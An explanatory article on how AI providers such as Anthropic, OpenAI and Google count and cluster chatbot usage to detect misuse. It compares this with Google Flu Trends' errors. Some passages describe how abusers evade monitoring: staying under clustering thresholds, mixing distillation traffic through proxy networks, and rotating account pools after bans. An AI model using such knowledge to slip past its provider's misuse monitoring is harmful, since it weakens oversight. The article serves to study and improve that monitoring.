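# Misreading anomalies in aggregate AI usage data for safety monitoring

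## How AI usage is counted, and how a spike appears

Companies that offer AI chatbots record the conversations and requests they handle, and several combine those records to learn what people use the systems for and whether any of that use is dangerous. The combined data, called aggregate usage telemetry, consists of counts and shares of AI use across many conversations or requests, grouped by topic, place, language or time. Safety staff search it for misuse that no single conversation would reveal, and outside researchers check the published portions for signs of harm. Both groups notice spikes, which are counts or shares well above what past values or comparable figures would suggest.

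In an invented example, questions to a chatbot about poisons rise sixfold in a week in a small country. The rise could be an artefact of measurement, with no change in what people asked. The software may have labelled or located conversations differently, the sample may have been tiny, or the total by which the analyst divides may have shrunk. The traffic could also be real but come from someone other than the apparent public, such as a program sending thousands of requests, or a reseller (someone who sells other people access to an AI service through their own accounts) whose customers live on another continent. Or more people in that country could be asking about poisons, possibly for harmless reasons, such as a murder trial on the evening news or a wet autumn that produces many mushrooms.

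A spike in AI usage data can come from a faulty label, which an engineer needs to fix, or from a network of fake accounts, which needs to be banned. It can also come from people in danger, and neither response would help them. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the count was produced.

### From a conversation to a number

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its counting system in unusual detail. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline in which AI models read conversations so that human analysts don't have to. The company has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, Anthropic, 2026), but the older name is still more familiar. Suppose a student in the small country opens a chat with Claude, gets help with a chemistry report, then with a cover letter, and finally asks which houseplants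 would poison a cat.

Whether a chat is counted depends on sampling. Clio analyzes a random sample of traffic, which Tamkin and colleagues drew in two ways. For their list of common tasks, they picked conversations at random, giving long and short chats the same chance of selection. For their comparison of languages, they picked the model's replies at random and then kept one entry per conversation, which gives a chat with thirty replies nearly thirty times the chance of a chat with one. Under this second method, a topic's share can grow just because conversations about it have become longer. An analyst can also filter the conversations first. Before the 2024 US elections, a model selected conversations that touched on American politics "even if only loosely", so any percentage calculated afterwards was a share of that selection, not of all use.

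In the next step, extraction, Clio records a set of attributes for each sampled conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. A program can count some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, such as language or topic, a model reads the chat and writes an answer. The topic answer is at most two sentences long and omits names. The later steps group and label these summaries, so a mistake here affects them too. The model can invent details, misread slang or sarcasm, or miss a reference to recent news. When Anthropic staff checked summaries by hand, the main fault they found was that the model left out some requests from long chats on several subjects, and typically kept the more harmful ones. Our student's afternoon may therefore be recorded as a question about poisoning a cat. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) puts conversations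 that span several topics at roughly 10% of Claude.ai use, and each conversation goes into only one cluster.

A cluster is a set of conversations that software has grouped by similarity and given one label. Clio turns each conversation's summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm then places k centre points among the summaries, assigns each summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The analyst chooses k, which may be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated traffic they could send without it forming its own cluster.

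K-means divides any dataset into k clusters, whether or not the data has natural groupings. Conversations mostly do not, and Tamkin and colleagues describe them as a continuum. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusterings. Small variations in how the model words its summaries can scatter one topic over several clusters, while a small topic may share a cluster with quite different ones. This makes clusters hard to compare from week to week. If the first week's run spread the poison questions over gardening, pet care and household safety, and the second week's run grouped them together, a new poison cluster would appear even if users had asked no more poison questions than before.

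Anthropic advises researchers to measure how common something is with a classifier, a model that assigns each conversation to one of a fixed set of categories, and to use open-ended clusters to see what each category contains. Fixed categories can stay the same from week to week, but the classifier may wrongly flag harmless conversations. The share of harmless conversations it flags is its false positive rate. When a behaviour has a low base rate, meaning it is rare among all conversations, even a small false positive rate can fill the count with harmless conversations.

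Once the clusters exist, a model names them. It reads 50 summaries drawn at random from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a short description and a name of at most about ten words. In a cluster of 5,000 conversations, the sample from inside covers 1% of them. The name can be too broad or fit only some of the conversations, and the model's instructions encourage it to state harms plainly. A model then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy by proposing broader headings and placing each cluster under one of them, even if several would fit. A cluster on plants and pets could sit under household advice in one run and under dangerous substances in the next, and someone watching only the top level would see the dangerous substances heading grow.

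Clio applies its privacy checks last. It discards any cluster below an aggregation threshold, the minimum number of accounts or conversations a result needs before anyone may see it, and a model then removes clusters whose descriptions could identify someone. By the measure Tamkin and colleagues used, about 10% of raw conversations contained private information, as did about 1.5% of summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The threshold also makes changes in usage harder to interpret, because a topic just under it one week and just over it the next goes from absent to present, with no earlier figure to compare. The system merges some clusters that are too small to release on their own, so a released cluster can combine distinct activities. Anthropic also plans to raise its minimums substantially, after which small topics may disappear from its releases even if their use has not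 changed.

### Research runs and safety runs

When researchers use Clio as described so far, their results stay above the thresholds and nobody can trace them to an account. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a different version, which the company runs for its safety systems. These safety runs have no minimum cluster size and no final privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. They also include some of the traffic that reaches Claude through other companies' software, which the 2024 paper's published figures leave out. Staff found networks of automated accounts this way, though Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a cluster alone.

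In a research run, our spike would appear as a cluster about poisons, with its size and perhaps a breakdown by language. With a safety run, an analyst could find out whether the questions came from four hundred accounts or from four, when those accounts opened, and whether they all used the same wording. Analysts usually need those details to tell an organized program from interest among the general public. They still couldn't be sure of intent, since conversations only show what people asked. And because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, neither kind of run is very good at finding a single extreme case.

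The breakdown by country is recent. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed the lack of geographic analysis as one of Clio's privacy protections. By 2026, Anthropic was giving outside researchers clusters by country.

### Counts, shares and rates

A count is the number of conversations, messages or requests. A rate is a count divided by another number, called the denominator. When the denominator is the total count of the same things, such as all sampled conversations, the rate is a share. Comparisons between countries often use the working-age population as the denominator instead. A usage index divides a place's share of AI use by its share of that population, so a country with 0.1% of the use and 0.2% of the working-age population scores 0.5. An over-representation ratio divides a topic's share of use in one place by its share worldwide. If 0.6% of a country's conversations and 0.2% of the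 world's are about poisons, the ratio is 3.

All of these can move while the count stands still. The table follows the small country through an ordinary week and three invented alternatives.

| Week | Poison questions | All conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| School holiday, homework stops | 20 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Most other use moves to another product | 20 | 1,667 | 1.2% |
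| Poison questions double, total falls by two thirds | 40 | 3,333 | 1.2% |

In the holiday week, the share is two and a half times its usual level, although the same number of people asked about poisons as before. The change in a share equals the change in the count divided by the change in the total. A sixfold rise can come from six times as many questions, a total cut to a sixth, or a doubled count over a total cut to a third. These cases can be distinguished by the count but not by the share alone, so the count is the figure to ask for first. It can also mislead, however, because it rises whenever a service gains users.

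A fall in the total big enough to produce a sixfold rise alone would be hard to overlook. Smaller shifts happen all the time. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coding was moving out of the Claude.ai chat product and into automated use elsewhere, and that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic in February, down from 24% in November. All other tasks therefore rose from 76% to 81% of traffic, an average relative gain of about 7% that did not require more requests for any of them.

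Published figures are often only relative. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its first country-by-country data in *From asking to doing* (2026), which gives topics as shares of messages and ranks countries by messages per person. Messages about images and other media reached 7.8% of the total after OpenAI launched a new image tool in April, so the combined share of all other topics had to fall. Ranks are even weaker evidence than shares, because a country can move up when messages per person fall in the countries ranked above it.

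Calling something a spike also requires a baseline, the level expected under normal conditions. Last week is a poor baseline for the first week of the school holidays, and the same week a year ago may be worse if the service has since doubled in size. Usage in other countries can serve as a baseline if they resemble the one in question. A baseline is different from ground truth, which is an independent measurement used to check a signal. For a rise in questions about poison, ground truth might be calls to a poisons hotline or hospital admissions.

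### What each observer can see

Most published figures describe chat products, the websites and apps where people exchange messages with a model. Models also receive requests from other software through an API (application programming interface). Anthropic (2026) treats Claude.ai traffic as consumer use and its API traffic as mostly business use. OpenAI's public data cover individual ChatGPT plans and exclude enterprise accounts and its coding product, Codex. The data therefore probably understate business and technical work, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges.

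The number of requests sent through an API is a poor guide to the number of people behind them. One customer's program can send more requests in an hour than a town's worth of chatbot users, and much of this traffic will be templated, meaning that the requests share a fixed prompt with only the details changed. A thousand such requests may come from a thousand people using an app, or from one person's script working through a spreadsheet.

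The provider, the company that runs the model, has the fullest view of usage because it can hold and compare the text, account, payment details, network address and timing. Its view still has gaps. Clio skips organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data, and when a business builds its own app on the API, the provider may know the business but not the person typing.

OpenRouter is an intermediary that passes its customers' requests on to hundreds of models from more than 60 providers, so it can see a customer move from one maker's model to another's, which no single provider can. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed its records of billions of requests without seeing any text. Their topic labels came from an automatic classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of prompts, using no more than the first 1,000 characters of each. If a prompt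 is built from a template, those characters may be fixed instructions, with the user's question further down. The researchers identified country by the account's billing location. They measured volume in tokens, the short chunks of text that models process, so one program submitting a 100,000-token document counts as much as 500 people asking 200-token questions. Consistent topic labels began only in May 2025, so there is no earlier baseline for topics.

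Outside researchers usually get either good coverage or good detail. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had good coverage. It drew on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations that Anthropic sampled between 25 April and 9 May 2026, but the Stanford team received only a set of clusters, each with its size, a description and tables of how its attributes overlapped. Anthropic had removed under 5% of the conversations beforehand on policy grounds. The data include 153 country clusters, or about 1,600 conversations per country on average, with far fewer for small countries. If 0.2% of conversations were about poisons, an average country would have about three, too few to publish. The data also come from a single sampling window, so they can't show a spike, which requires two measurements of the same thing.

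Researchers who need more detail use conversations that users have agreed to share. WildChat is a public collection gathered by offering free access to chatbots. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), it includes the full text, the time, the country and state, and a scrambled form of the network address. An outsider can therefore read the poison questions and check whether they repeat one another. But people who accept free access in return for their transcripts do not represent the general public, and Anthropic found WildChat more casual and creative than its own traffic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) instead used chat histories donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It sorted them by OpenAI's 24 published categories and then, because those are deliberately coarse, sorted them again with software that found its own topics. The category "Seeking Information",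 for example, covers both medical symptoms and celebrity gossip. If it held a fifth of the small country's messages, the sixfold rise in poison questions, from 0.2% of messages to 1.2%, would raise its share by only about one percentage point.

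## The case for treating spikes as warnings

The people who run this kind of monitoring accept that their counts are rough. They defend it because some abuse can't be detected in any single conversation, however carefully a company reads it. OpenAI takes the same view, saying in an October 2025 report quoted by Gizmodo that it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

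The clearest example comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude. A typical prompt from the campaigns Anthropic found asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and give insights "grounded in real data and supported by complete and transparent reasoning". A consultant might send this prompt in the course of ordinary work, but it looks suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

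Anthropic said three rival developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. Most of what made the traffic suspicious appeared only when someone compared the accounts.

### What Clio found

Tamkin and colleagues report three cases in which Clio led Anthropic to remove accounts.

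One large cluster held requests for keywords that help a web page rank higher in search results. The requests were all about the same topic and came from many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. When staff investigated the accounts, they found an automated network using the free version of Claude to produce search-engine spam, and they banned it.

Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts, all using an identical and fairly complex prompt structure. Each of these conversations broke the rules, so an ordinary filter could have caught some of them. But Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation. It says it removed these accounts because they were coordinated, which a filter that scores each conversation separately can't detect.

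The remaining case began with a large amount of traffic from several accounts. An investigation showed that their owners were reselling access to Claude without permission, and Anthropic removed those accounts as well.

Staff became suspicious because many accounts were doing the same thing or a few were doing too much. The topics gave them little reason for suspicion, since search-engine keywords are an ordinary, lawful subject and a reseller's customers may ask about anything. Clio has an advantage over simpler tools in detecting these patterns because it compares meanings. According to Tamkin and colleagues, several of the operations used formats that a search for repeated text would have missed.

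These cases are good evidence that a provider can find abuse this way. They are weaker evidence that an outsider who sees only topic shares could do the same, because the published figures leave out the account details that settled each case. In a research run, the resellers' few accounts might have fallen below the aggregation threshold. Tamkin and colleagues also don't say how many odd-looking clusters staff investigated and found to be harmless, so readers can't tell from the paper how often an odd cluster means abuse.

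None of the three clusters is described as a sudden rise. Clio's interface lets an analyst colour clusters by growth rate, which makes fast-growing topics easy to find, but these clusters stood out because they were large and uniform. They count as spikes only when compared with other clusters. If the accounts had been busy for months, comparing the clusters with their own past might have shown nothing unusual.

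### Campaigns reported in 2026

Google has described a campaign much like the ones Anthropic found. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports more than 100,000 prompts designed to make the company's Gemini model write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Because the questions covered many kinds of tasks, Google inferred that someone wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the campaign while it was still running.

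Anthropic had treated traffic concentrated in a few areas as a hallmark of distillation, whereas Google treated a wide range of questions as a clue. Both readings make sense, since a campaign can pursue one skill across many subjects. No single traffic pattern therefore identifies this kind of abuse, and an analyst needs some idea of what the sender wants before either pattern is informative.

Monitoring total usage also helps when operators can get around bans on individual accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them before it acts, instead of removing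 them one at a time.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's newer methods cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. But a fall in detected harvesting is hard to interpret by itself, because it would also occur if distillers had learned to avoid detection.

### A product launch and an election

Anthropic has also used Clio when it expected trouble but didn't know what form it would take. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop, an ability it calls computer use. The company had tested the model for risks beforehand but assumed that it had missed some. Tamkin and colleagues report that staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was operating a computer. They used the results to adjust safety measures and act against accounts that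 broke the rules.

A new feature has no baseline, so any use of it is an increase from zero. Clio could still help because staff used the clusters to survey what people were doing, which did not require any cluster to be larger than expected.

People expect political conversations to increase before an election, so an alarm triggered by an increase would have been useless before the 2024 US general elections. Staff instead ran Clio on conversations about American politics and reviewed the clusters. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works or help with academic data analysis. Others led to further runs, limited manual review and, in some cases, the removal of accounts.

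Anthropic had worried about disinformation campaigns and the impersonation of officials. Most of the election-related activity it removed was much more ordinary use by people generating campaign material, which its policies prohibit. If the company had published only the rise in political use, readers would probably have imagined something worse.

Aggregate data can also reveal errors in other monitoring tools. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Such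 errors are harder to dismiss as flukes when they appear across a whole cluster than in a single conversation. Because the comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, it would miss any mistake that the model and the classifiers share.

### Tax day as a test

Spikes would be of little use as warnings if usage data didn't track events at all. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, provides good evidence that they do. Earlier editions used seven-day samples, but for this one Anthropic sampled some conversations every day, which let it track use by day and hour.

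On April 14, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on deadline day and dropped sharply the day after. Use also followed the daily routine, with requests for news at 7 a.m. and recipe requests reaching 2.3 times their average at 6 p.m. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

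These figures are shares, so they can rise when total use falls. Suppose 35 of every 100 conversations are personal. If the other 65 fell to 36 on a Saturday, the personal share would rise to 49% without one additional personal conversation. The peak in sleep advice at about 5 a.m. may partly have the same cause, since few other people are awake to ask about anything else.

The tax figure is more reliable, since total use of Claude is very unlikely to have fallen to an eighth of its usual level on an ordinary Tuesday. The rise is large partly because the baseline is from May, when Americans have less reason to think about tax than in the weeks before the deadline. A comparison with late March would probably have given a smaller multiple. But the timing of the rise and fall would be very hard to explain as a coincidence.

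Tax day works here like a positive control in a laboratory, which is a sample known to contain the substance a test looks for. If the test comes back negative, something is wrong with the test. A tax deadline should produce conversations about tax, so if Anthropic's figures had stayed flat in mid-April, that would have been a reason to doubt the sampling, the labels or the dates. The figures rose, so the system can detect at least one large, abrupt change in what people ask.

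The control shows that a real event can produce a spike, but someone monitoring the data who sees an unexplained spike needs to know how often spikes come from real events. Suppose that a company checks 1,000 combinations of topic and country each week, that five of them contain a real change worth knowing about, and that its system flags all five. If the system also flags 2% of the other 995 because of labelling errors, small samples or one busy program, that adds about 20 false alarms, so only about one flag in five marks a real change.

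Tax day is evidence that the system catches real changes, but it doesn't tell us whether the 2% false-positive rate is right. The share of flags that are real depends heavily on that rate. If it were 0.1%, about five flags in six would be real, compared with fewer than one in twenty at 10%.

To estimate how often spikes are false alarms, an analyst needs negative controls, cases where nothing relevant happened and the figure should stay level. Anthropic's chart of tax conversations provides a partial control by separating the United States from the rest of the world, since most other countries don't share the US filing deadline. A fuller test would count how often spikes occur across many topics in many uneventful weeks.

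Anthropic's analysts could correctly attribute the rise to the tax deadline because they already knew its date. In a country with no tax deadline, the same rise might come from a new law, a fraud ring preparing false refund claims, or an accounting firm that had just automated its work. People running a network of fake accounts also have a reason to hide what they are asking about, which taxpayers do not, so a system that tracks taxpayers closely may still miss the network.

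The monitors' best reply is a case where they recognised misuse first and could then check it against outside evidence. One of the three distillation campaigns comes close. Anthropic detected it while it was still active, before the developer behind it had released the model being trained, and confirmed the timing against that developer's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, as one would expect of someone harvesting the best answers available. Other companies had seen the actors behind some of the campaigns on their own platforms.

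People can sometimes read an unexplained pattern correctly, but in this case they needed more than a chart of topics. They used network addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany each request) and knowledge of the developer's plans.

### Limits the monitors accept

Tamkin and colleagues call Clio's outputs "a starting point" for insights and leads, and say they need further validation before anyone bases a decision on them. Microsoft (2026) similarly advises companies investigating the use of its AI products to establish who used a system, when, and what data it reached, and to weigh unusual usage against that background. TechInformed reports that, in its guidance, Microsoft treats more than 50 uses of its Copilot assistant by one person in an hour as worth checking, but warns that enthusiastic users, automated workflows and testing can produce the same pattern.

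The absence of a spike is even weaker evidence. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent, because its steps are imperfect and people may try to evade it. Anthropic found one proxy network, a service that passes on other people's requests through its own accounts, running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation traffic with its other customers' unrelated requests. This mixing makes the suspicious requests a smaller share of what each account sends. Clio's weakness with single extreme cases matters most when there is no spike, because one case of the gravest kinds of misuse may be enough to cause serious harm.

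Companies therefore don't rely on usage patterns alone. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists its detection tools as one source of leads, along with its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Published cases don't always make clear which source provided the first lead. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that the company banned for writing social media posts under false identities. It cites the users' prompts and matching posts on X as evidence, but doesn't say how OpenAI first noticed the accounts.

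OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network based in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams, which may have reached hundreds of targets. Much of what the network asked for was translation, dating profiles and office paperwork, including records of workers' debts and fines. A few hundred more requests to translate a friendly message would barely register in a count by topic. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, which the scammers were using to talk to some of their victims.

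## The case for distrust: what tracking disease by web searches got wrong

The best-documented failure of this kind of monitoring predates chatbots. From November 2008 to August 2015, Google Flu Trends published estimates of flu in the United States based on Google searches. It had almost everything someone monitoring AI usage could want, including billions of records, a clear target and weekly government measurements of the same thing. Its early estimates were good, but it then missed the start of a pandemic, and a few years later it reported more than twice as much flu as doctors were seeing.

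The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), asks a network of doctors and clinics what percentage of their patients' visits are for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. Collecting and processing the reports took the CDC one to two weeks, while Google could produce an estimate in about a day.

### Fifty million searches and four winters

The method comes from Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They counted each of the 50 million most common searches in the United States by week and by state. They then divided each count by the total number of searches in that state that week to get the search's share.

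The team fitted 450 million small models, one for each of 50 million searches in each of nine regions, to measure how closely the search's share followed the CDC's percentage. It ranked the searches by how well they fitted, added them together in that order, and checked each total against weeks held back from the fitting. Accuracy was highest with 45 searches and dropped steeply after the team added the 81st, "oscar nominations".

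The final model had one input:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and Q is the combined share of the 45 searches. The logit of a proportion x is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), which keeps the estimates between 0 and 100%. The error is ε, and the two β values are constants that Ginsberg and colleagues fitted to 1,152 data points, from 128 weeks in nine regions. On 42 later weeks that they had not used for fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

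The software selected searches without any information about which ones concerned flu. All 45 it selected had some connection with flu, but 19 of the 55 it ranked next had none. Some of those 19 were about high school basketball, which Americans play during flu season.

Those 19 searches are a sign of how easily a method like this can overfit, or match the accidents of one dataset so closely that it fails on new data. Suppose flu in a town either rose or fell in each of ten weeks. Someone who guessed each week by tossing a coin would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. We might wonder what they knew if they were the only person who tried, but if 50 million people tried, about 49,000 would succeed by luck, and about half of those would be wrong in the eleventh week.

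Google's test was much stricter than this, because a search had to follow flu in all nine regions. But the 1,152 data points were far from independent, because they came from four winters and flu tends to rise and fall at similar times in neighbouring regions. Searches for anything people did every winter could therefore score well. Holding back some weeks for a final check gave little protection, since those weeks were mostly from a fifth winter, when seasonal activities such as basketball returned. Only an outbreak at another time of year could show how far the model had learned to detect winter rather than flu.

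Ginsberg and colleagues warned that a recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alert in their system, and that in a pandemic worried but healthy people might search as if they were ill. They called search data "most useful as a means to spur further investigation", and Tamkin and colleagues wrote something similar about Clio 15 years later.

### A pandemic in spring

A new flu virus, H1N1, was spreading in the United States by late April 2009. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) compared ten years of Google's flu estimates with clinical reports in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. They calculated a baseline for each week of the year and added up how far each source rose above it. For the spring wave, the total was 10.3 percentage points in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of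 emergency department visits in the worst week, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

Yet the national estimates tracked the CDC's figures closely that spring by one common measure, with an R² of 0.91. R² is the square of the correlation, which measures whether two series move together, regardless of the size of the movements. If the true figure rises from 2% to 4% to 8% while the estimate rises from 1.0% to 1.1% to 1.3%, the correlation is perfect, but the estimate is useless for planning hospital beds.

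Correlation can also depend heavily on a few weeks. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) got a correlation of 0.29 when they used a somewhat longer period and left out two weeks of exceptional news coverage. The team, from Google and the CDC, also found that the original model tracked the timing of the larger autumn wave well, with a correlation of 0.92, although its estimates were much too low. The claim that Google missed the pandemic completely is therefore true only of the first wave.

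Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to match the CDC's figures throughout the pandemic. But 48% of the original model's search volume concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people looked these up less than the earlier pattern predicted. Cook and colleagues suggest that the complications of the new illness, its arrival in spring and changes in how people sought care may all have contributed. The model relied on the ratio of searches to illness in ordinary winter flu, and that ratio no longer held.

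Google released a revised model in September 2009. It used about 160 searches instead of about 40, and searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of their volume, up from 8%. The new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the spring wave, but Google had used data from that wave to build the model, so the real test was the autumn. Nationally, the estimates followed the autumn outbreak closely, though they put its total size about a quarter too low. In New York City they peaked three weeks too early.

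Google also replaced its earlier estimates with the new model's estimates for the same weeks, according to Olson and colleagues. A first-time visitor to the site that autumn would have seen a national chart that followed the spring outbreak well, with no sign that the service had missed it at the time. An AI company that relabels old conversations with a new classifier can change its past figures in the same way, so outside researchers need the original figures as well as the revised ones.

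### A hundred weeks too high

The revised model later erred in the other direction. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues report in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that the model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. Random errors would have been more evenly split between overestimates and underestimates. In the first week of 2012 the estimate was about 65% too high, but flu levels were so low that the error was just over one percentage point and attracted little attention.

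The next winter, Google's estimates were far too high. For the week beginning 13 January 2013, Google estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC reported 4.52%. Olson and colleagues found that Google's total above the baseline for the whole season was 2.7 times the official one, although the R² was still 0.90. By Google's measure, the season was easily the worst for flu in more than a decade, whereas the CDC called it moderately severe.

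In *Google Disease Trends* (2013), Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues blamed the error on heavy news coverage, which they argued had led worried people to search for flu. Google already had software to remove sudden jumps in searches, but it was designed for the three to seven days that a burst of news usually lasts. In 2012–13 the extra searches continued for the whole season. The engineers also recalled that when the service launched, the *New York Times* printed one of the search terms in the model, and searches for it immediately rose. This was one reason Google kept its list of terms secret.

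Lazer and colleagues doubted that news coverage was the main cause. It could not explain the large proportional errors of the previous winter, and the revised model had performed relatively well for the period of the 2009 swine flu panic. They also noticed that Google's chart comparing its errors with news coverage seemed to omit news data from before 2010, including coverage of that panic and of the 2005–06 bird flu scare.

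They put more weight on two faults they had described in *Science* in March 2014. One was "big data hubris", their term for treating a huge dataset as a substitute for ordinary measurement instead of an addition to it. Fifty million searches contain no temperature readings or throat swabs, and collecting more would not have made a search for "flu" a better sign that the person typing it was ill. Google's model also did not use the CDC's latest reports, which would have exposed the error within weeks. An overestimate one week usually followed an overestimate the week before, so even a simple correction could have removed much of the error.

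They called the other fault "algorithm dynamics", meaning that the company kept changing the product that produced the data. Google reported in June 2011 that its search engine now suggested additional searches, and in February 2012 that it had begun listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever. Suppose that 1,000 people with flu each search for "flu", and that 300 of them then click on a new suggestion, "flu treatment". Flu searches rise by 30% while the number of sick people stays the same, so a model trained before the change would wrongly indicate a growing outbreak.

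The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The run of overestimates began in August 2011, soon after the first of the two changes, and searches about flu treatments and telling flu from a cold rose and fell with Google's errors. The diagnosis feature came too late to have started the run. Google never published the full list of searches in its model, so nobody outside the company could check whether it included the affected ones. News and product changes may both have contributed, perhaps in different winters.

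The failure was embarrassing because it took so little to do better. Three-week-old CDC figures gave a better idea of current flu than Google's fresh estimates did. Over the period that Lazer's team examined, Google's estimates had an average error of 0.49 percentage points. A projection from old official figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.31 points, and adding Google's estimates to the projection reduced its error to 0.23.

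### When the news names a symptom

Loss of smell and taste offers a cleaner test of how news affects searches, because researchers can date when the press began to describe it as a sign of COVID-19. *Assessment of the Impact of Media Coverage on COVID-19–Related Google Trends Data* (2020), which covers Google searches in 17 countries, puts that date at 16 March 2020. In 15 of the countries, searches for anosmia and ageusia, the medical names for these symptoms, rose that week or the week after. Searches for "coronavirus" rose and peaked at similar times in all 17 countries, even though their epidemics differed.

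News coverage could easily explain searches for "anosmia", a word few people know until they read it somewhere. But *Need of care in interpreting Google Trends-based COVID-19 infodemiological study results* (2021) reports similar evidence for everyday Japanese phrases. It used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series help predict another beyond what the second series' own past values can predict. Searches for "loss of smell" and "sense of smell" appeared to predict the share of COVID-19 tests that came back positive. Once the analysis accounted for how often the media used the same phrases, neither link was statistically significant (p = 0.257 and 0.384, against a usual threshold of 0.05). The searches may still have carried information about illness, but the study could not separate it from the effect of the news.

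News coverage can also prompt searches by people who really are ill. Someone who has lost their sense of smell may think nothing of it until they read in a newspaper that it matters, and then search. News coverage is also not simple to measure. *Tracking COVID-19 using taste and smell loss Google searches* (2020) found that early March articles in Italy and the United States that mentioned loss of taste or smell were about something other than COVID-19.

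A search term that is almost worthless as a signal in the week of a headline may be useful a year later. *Longitudinal Association of COVID-19 Hospitalization and Death with Online Search* (Toomre, Kandula and Shaman, 2023) found that over several years, searches for loss of smell or taste had a robust association with later hospital admissions and deaths. One possible reason is that the symptom had stopped being news, so people who had it made up a larger share of those searching for it.

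### What official figures could repair

Defenders of search data say that Google's mistake was to use it alone. The best-known alternative is ARGO, which Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built from public search data and the CDC's past reports:

yₜ = μ + (α₁yₜ₋₁ + … + α₅₂yₜ₋₅₂) + (β₁X₁,ₜ + … + β₁₀₀X₁₀₀,ₜ) + εₜ

Here yₜ is the logit of the CDC's flu percentage in week t, μ is a constant and εₜ is the error. The first bracket contains the official figures for the previous 52 weeks, each with a weight α. The second contains the current week's search volumes, on a logarithmic scale, for 100 search terms, each with a weight β.

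ARGO relearns its weights every week from the latest two years of data. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, which pushes the weights of uninformative searches to zero and leaves, on average, only 14 of the 100 searches. One list of candidate searches included "basketball standings", and ARGO often gave such terms no weight. If searches run too high one week, ARGO shifts weight away from them after the next official report.

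Yang and colleagues compared the methods by root mean square error, which measures the typical size of a method's errors and gives large ones extra weight. The table divides each method's error by the error from repeating the previous week's CDC figure, so a value above 1 means the method did worse than repeating that figure.

| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
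| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 |
| CDC figures for the last three weeks | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| Both of these together | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

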